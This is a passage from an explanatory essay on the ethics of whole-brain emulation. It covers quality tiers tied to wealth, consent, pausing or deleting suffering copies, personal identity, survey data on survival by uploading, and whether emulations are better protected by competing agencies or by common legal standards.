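They regard even a broad set of tests as necessary but not sufficient for judging fidelity. Tests of skill are an even poorer guide to moral status. A damaged emulation might fail every memory test and still feel pain, so its operator should not protect it less because of a low score, which might instead mean that it needs more help.

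### Why wealth could determine the quality of a copy

Since accuracy costs money, companies might sell emulations at different levels of quality. Linssen and Koene expect speed to be one of the most obvious differences. Someone with a faster emulation could react sooner in business or financial trading, earn more, and use the money to buy further improvements. People who could afford only a cheap emulation might live with mental or physical impairments. A cheap design might cause mental disorders that do not occur in biological brains.

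Companies could charge separately for backups and protection from attack. Linssen and Koene imagine a computer virus that tortures an emulation until someone pays a ransom. A person on the cheapest plan might therefore have a worse memory and a greater risk of torture.

Competition could reduce prices, as they point out, but an emulation might not be able to switch companies easily. If one company's model worked only on that company's specialised hardware, an emulation that switched could lose accuracy or fail to run at all.

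### Consent to the first emulation

Making a human emulation would probably destroy the original brain. Live Science compares this to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. The first volunteer would face the greatest risk, since later ones would benefit from the mistakes of the first attempt. A dying person might think they had nothing to lose, but a badly flawed emulation could suffer for a long time, which might be worse than death.

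A competent adult may be entitled to take that risk for themselves, but it is less clear that they can consent for the emulation. If the emulation is the same person, the earlier consent might still count, but the emulation should be able to withdraw it, as participants in medical research normally can. If the emulation is someone new, the volunteer has decided for another person. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, points out that an emulation cannot accept or refuse its own creation. Children don't consent to being born either, but they usually grow out of their dependence on their parents, while an emulation might depend on its operator for as long as it exists.

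A flawed emulation might not remember agreeing to the experiment. Before the scan, the volunteer and the researchers could agree on which signs of distress would stop the run and who would make decisions for the emulation if it could not communicate. If the emulation could express a preference, its present wishes should normally count for more than this agreement, especially since its needs and goals might have changed.

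### Pausing, editing and deleting a suffering copy

If an emulation seems to be in severe distress, the best first response is to pause it. Pausing stops any suffering immediately, loses nothing, and gives engineers time to look for the fault. The emulation would not experience the pause.

But a pause that never ends is hard to distinguish from death, and even a temporary one has drawbacks. After ten years, the emulation's friends might have moved on or died. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg has asked whether emulations should have a right to run in real time so that they can take part in the ordinary world. If an emulation is paused without its consent, someone independent should have to review the pause by a set date.

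Engineers might then edit the emulation. Restoring a connection that the software had missed would be like repairing an injury. But Linssen and Koene note that an operator could replace every neuron of one type while the emulation was running, or stimulate its reward system directly to make it feel good. Some people would call direct stimulation unethical, and others would see it as part of a right to control one's own mind. That right belongs to the emulation, not the operator. An operator who used stimulation to stop complaints might hide a fault without fixing it. If the emulation could not decide for itself, the safest rule would be to make the smallest change that relieved its distress.

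Linssen and Koene compare deleting an emulation at its own request to euthanasia. The operator would have to destroy the backups too, or someone could start the emulation again. Different companies and governments might have different rules about whether to grant the request.

Deletion is harder to judge when there are several copies. Suppose an operator saves an emulation at noon, runs it until six, and finds that it has been in agony all afternoon. The operator then deletes the six o'clock version and restarts the noon version. McKenzie and colleagues describe two views held by supporters of emulation. Some think the two versions became different people as soon as they diverged, so the deletion killed someone. Others think identity consists mainly of memories, so deleting a version may sometimes be acceptable if the memories survive. In this case only the afternoon's memories would be lost,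 and the person might be glad to lose them, but on both views the suffering still happened.

Sandberg is unsure whether researchers could store a flawed emulation and try to make a better one. A second attempt from the same scan might give the volunteer the future they had hoped for, but it would not help the flawed copy, which would remain in storage unless someone repaired it.

### Being conscious and being the same person

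A conscious emulation might not be the person whose brain it copies. The physicist Adrian Kent separates the questions of consciousness and personal identity in *Replication Ethics* (2019), a paper on the ethics of running the same life many times. Derek Parfit defended the view that people remain the same people over time only because their later thoughts and memories connect closely with their earlier ones. On this view, a conscious emulation with none of the original's memories would be someone new.

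Kent thinks that view may be right but that science could complicate it. He compares identity with fatherhood. Before anyone understood genetics, if a mother had several partners, people might reasonably have thought that the father was just whoever acted as the father and was accepted as one. The discovery of DNA revealed a further fact, genetic parentage, that many people now care about. A future theory of consciousness might similarly give people reason to say that an emulation on an ordinary computer is not the original person, even if it behaves identically.

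Consciousness might require only features that all human brains share, while identity, at least on Parfit's view, depends on details that differ between people. An emulation built from average human wiring might therefore be conscious without being anyone who had lived before. Identity of this kind would come in degrees. An emulation with 95 percent of someone's memories would have a much better claim to be that person than one with 5 percent, but no percentage is an obvious cutoff.

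The detail needed to preserve memories depends on how the brain stores them. Gizmodo reports that 312 neuroscientists in one survey largely agreed that memories have a physical basis, but did not agree on what it is. Of the 21 people who answered a similar question from McKenzie and colleagues, 17 agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on connections and synaptic strengths, not on molecular or subcellular details. If they are wrong, an emulation with every synapse in the right place could still fail to remember its past.

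### What philosophers and practitioners think about survival

Surveys give very different pictures of whether people think emulation would preserve the original person:

| Who answered | Question | Survival | Not survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,016 philosophers, 2020 | Is uploading survival or death? | 27% | 54% |
| 22 biostasis practitioners, 2025 | Would an optimal emulation be a revival? | 73% | 23% |
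| People interested in cryonics, 2022 | Would a digital copy be "you" in the ways that matter? | About half | About half |

The question to philosophers in PhilPapers' *Survey Results* was "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" The percentages include people who only leaned towards an answer, and another 19 percent gave some other response. The question does not specify how accurate the emulation is or whether it is conscious, so someone could answer "death" because they think the emulation would feel nothing or would be a conscious but different person. In the same survey, 39 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious. This suggests that some philosophers accept digital consciousness but not survival by uploading, although the two questions had different respondents and not all AI systems would be emulations.

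Biostasis means preserving people, usually after legal death, in the hope that future technology can revive them. McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 people who work or have worked in the field to take part in a survey, and 22 responded. The researchers asked them what they thought of emulation "as a revival option for yourself", assuming that it was "done optimally". They asked anyone uninterested in biostasis to imagine how someone who had signed up for it would answer. Thirteen respondents mostly or fully expected revival with continuous experience, and three leaned that way. One was unsure, one leaned against, and four mostly or fully expected it not to be revival.

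The respondents are a small, self-selected group, and several of the paper's authors work for or run organisations that preserve people. The respondents' answers also concern an ideal emulation, so they provide little information about a flawed one. One respondent observed that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would be enthusiastic about having survived simply because it was faithful. An emulation's belief that it is the original is therefore weak evidence that the belief is true.

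The third result comes from Frozen Futures' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*. Supporters of cryonics (biostasis at very low temperatures) were evenly divided on the question, despite their unusually strong interest in it.

### Competing protectors or common standards

Chomanski argues that an emulation's main problem would be its vulnerability. He starts from a definition by the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, under which B is vulnerable to A if B lacks something it needs to flourish, only A can supply it, and A is free to withhold it. B is less vulnerable if others can also supply it, if the need is less important, or if rules limit A's freedom to refuse. An emulation would depend on whoever controlled its hardware for almost everything, including its continued existence.

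Chomanski illustrates this with a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child. The child would have a good chance of a decent life, but an implant would let a man called Balthasar change the child's personality or kill the child at any time. Accepting the offer would be permissible if everyone always acted justly, and wrong if everyone enjoyed cruelty. In the real world, he thinks, the answer depends on whether institutions can stop people like Balthasar from abusing their power.

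He doubts that a single regulator could do this, because officials can be selfish or ignorant too, and powerful interests might gain control of a licensing system. He cites studies that found no effect of child protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and says there is little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect the people they are meant to. Voters could in principle correct a bad regulator, but he expects most to know and care little about emulations.

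Chomanski would instead let emulations pay competing agencies to protect them. An emulation unhappy with one agency could hire another, and rival agencies would have a financial reason to look for neglected customers. Emulations might also choose their citizenship, so governments would compete for their taxes. He presents these ideas as sketches.

Chomanski's plan works best for an emulation that can earn money, understand its situation and choose between agencies. A badly damaged emulation might be unable to do any of these, and might not even know it was missing memories that a better service could have preserved. Chomanski admits that, for similar reasons, emulated animals could not use the system. He suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages, though he notes that this could give those people an interest in abuse continuing. The same arrangement could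 cover impaired human emulations, but it would require courts and a legal definition of abuse.

Leaving is also harder for software than for a person moving to another country. An operator could send an emulation to a competitor and secretly keep a copy, which would be just as vulnerable as before. A paused emulation could not leave at all. Competition would therefore protect emulations only if every operator had to release them on request, delete any remaining copies and submit to inspections.

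Linssen and Koene want common legal and ethical standards for the accuracy of emulations, with a minimum set of tests. They suggest that rules on minimum fidelity, backups and protection from viruses could work like human rights laws, and that emulated people could own the hardware they run on. They also want clear rules on who is liable for defects in the original copy or damage from running it at too low a fidelity.

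Such standards would help most where competition is weakest, because emulations could benefit from them without being rich or capable. Chomanski's objections still apply to whoever enforces the rules. A minimum fidelity would also be hard to set, since nobody knows which tests or scores would be enough. A very high standard could make emulation unaffordable for most people.

The case for common rules is stronger for basic protections than for a precise level of accuracy. Rules could guarantee a right to leave, ban secret copies and provide an independent advocate for any emulation that cannot speak for itself, all without settling which time step is best. Companies could still compete by offering better service above that minimum. A fidelity standard should restrict which new emulations companies may create, without removing protection from existing ones that fall below it. Otherwise, an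 operator could make a damaged copy and then use the damage as grounds for deleting it.
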